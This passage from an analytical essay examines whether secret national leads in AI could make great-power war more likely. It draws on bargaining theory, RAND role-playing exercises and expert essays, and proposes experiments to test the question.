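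Nuclear weapons do not protect everyone. Fearon notes that drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh from opponents without nuclear weapons. Even a nuclear power may not risk its cities over marginal territory. Fearon also considers a Chinese attack on Taiwan, in which better targeting could help China disable American forces in the region early. If leaders expect such a war to stay limited, they may expect costs much closer to 0.20 than to 0.80, and a disagreement about AI could matter a great deal.

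AI might also make leaders less sure of their own armed forces. As AI gets better at breaking into military computer systems, commanders will find it harder to know whether an enemy is already inside theirs. Fearon thinks this should reduce confidence in almost any complex operation and, if both sides are about equally vulnerable, could be "a mild force for peace". But if one side could find and remove every enemy intrusion while disabling the other side's communications, it would have good reason to be confident, at least for a while.

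### How long a lead stays secret

Two countries cannot keep disagreeing about a lead once both know about it, and information about AI often leaks. In the collection's last essay, Vaynman and Volpe also expect the major powers to reach important milestones at about the same time. They think the size and duration of any lead would be so uncertain that its holder would have little incentive to do anything drastic.

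The side with a short lead could instead be tempted to act before its rival catches up. This closing window could matter even if both sides agree on the size of the lead. The decision to act would depend on whether that side could use the AI in time. An army that needs two years to adopt a new model gains little from a six-month lead.

A country with a secret AI lead could also reveal it to win concessions, unless doing so would help the enemy counter it. Kreps expects democracies to see some value in publishing test results, while authoritarian states, or any countries that hope to exploit a temporary edge, may prefer secrecy. China might think secrecy would help it deceive an enemy in a crisis.

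Revealing an AI lead corrects a rival's optimism, so the rival should offer better terms. But if the rival also concludes that the lead will soon grow much larger, it may prefer to attack now. Openness therefore helps most when the lead is stable or shrinking.

A company's secret lead may not affect its government's confidence. Private developers build most of the strongest AI, and political leaders may not know about a new model or may not believe what the company tells them. In the bargaining model, only the governments' beliefs matter. If neither government knows about the lead, it cannot make either of them want to fight, though they may agree on terms that knowing about it would have changed.

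### What role-playing exercises have found

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise that tested how advisers to the American president might react to news about AGI. Participants playing the advisers first heard intelligence reports that China would spend $200 billion trying to build AGI within 12 months. Later, an American company said it had reached a level of performance it considered AGI and asked for government support.

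Participants who thought the first country with AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would require the government to bypass its normal procedures. Their view of that advantage also affected how seriously they took options that could destabilise relations with China. Those who worried more about AI safety were more willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. Participants also had to judge for themselves whether the technical claims were true.

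This supports Mueller's view that beliefs about AI shape decisions. But Predd and colleagues did not assign those beliefs at random, so people who already favoured tough policies may also have been more inclined to believe in a decisive advantage. The participants advised only the American side, so the exercise could not show whether two governments would become overconfident together.

Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) describes another role-playing game, which includes several governments and companies. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its most powerful AI. The game's developers said this concern had been growing over time. Players do not suffer the consequences of a war, so the game is a poor guide to how often real governments would attack. But it does suggest that players readily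 fear a rival's lead, perhaps more readily than they feel confident in their own.

RAND researchers have generally judged a major war over AI to be unlikely. Zachary Burdette, Mueller and two colleagues reached that conclusion in a July 2025 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*. In his own essay, Mueller observes that deterrence usually works, that great powers can see how much they would lose in a war with each other, and that leaders dislike knowingly taking large risks. He sees no reason why wars over AI should be harder to deter than other wars, unless leaders come to think that AI makes the world much more dangerous.

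*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines that exception and sets out the conditions that would make a preventive attack more or less likely. The newsletter Import AI concludes from their research that AI makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. It adds that experts who convince leaders that AI will transform the balance of power may help them to prepare, but may also give them a reason to attack. Mueller accordingly advises the country in the lead not to exaggerate what AGI would do for its armed forces, though he admits that the American government has less influence over such expectations than the companies do.

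So far, neither the United States nor China seems close to panic. Mazarr writes that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual contest in which using AI matters as much as having the best model. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the central goal that it is in Silicon Valley. The two countries' leaders discussed AI in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks.

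These reports contain a mild form of disagreement. If Americans think the best model will decide the contest and the Chinese think the widest use of AI will, both can expect to win even if they agree about whose models are better. That kind of optimism doesn't depend on secrecy, so revealing the models would not end it.

### Evidence that would settle the question

Whether secret AI leads would cause war depends heavily on how much AI changes the odds of winning. Wars in which one side has much better AI can offer some evidence if researchers can separate the effect of AI from that of better training, more weapons or stronger allies. Military exercises against an opponent who is free to adapt would also help.

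It matters just as much whether leaders think AI could protect them from nuclear retaliation. Their spending gives some clues. A government that builds more decoys, mobile launchers and submarines probably fears a rival's AI but expects to still be able to strike back. One that spends on finding and destroying enemy launchers, and plans for few losses at home, may believe it can escape retaliation.

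Governments' private intelligence assessments would show whether leaders are hopeful or afraid. Predictions that a secret programme will bring an easy victory would support O'Hanlon's worry, while predictions that a war would be hard now and unwinnable later would support Brundage's. Governments rarely release such assessments in time to be useful, but researchers could study the same beliefs in an exercise with two competing teams.

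The organisers could secretly give an AI lead to one team, both or neither, and ask each team to estimate its chance of winning and its expected losses. The teams could then bargain, and the organisers could ask for new estimates after one team refused an offer. If both teams started out too hopeful but lowered their estimates after a refusal, that would support Fey and Ramsay's argument. The organisers could also vary whether the teams had nuclear weapons, to see whether the prospect of retaliation still restrained a team that believed it had a decisive lead.
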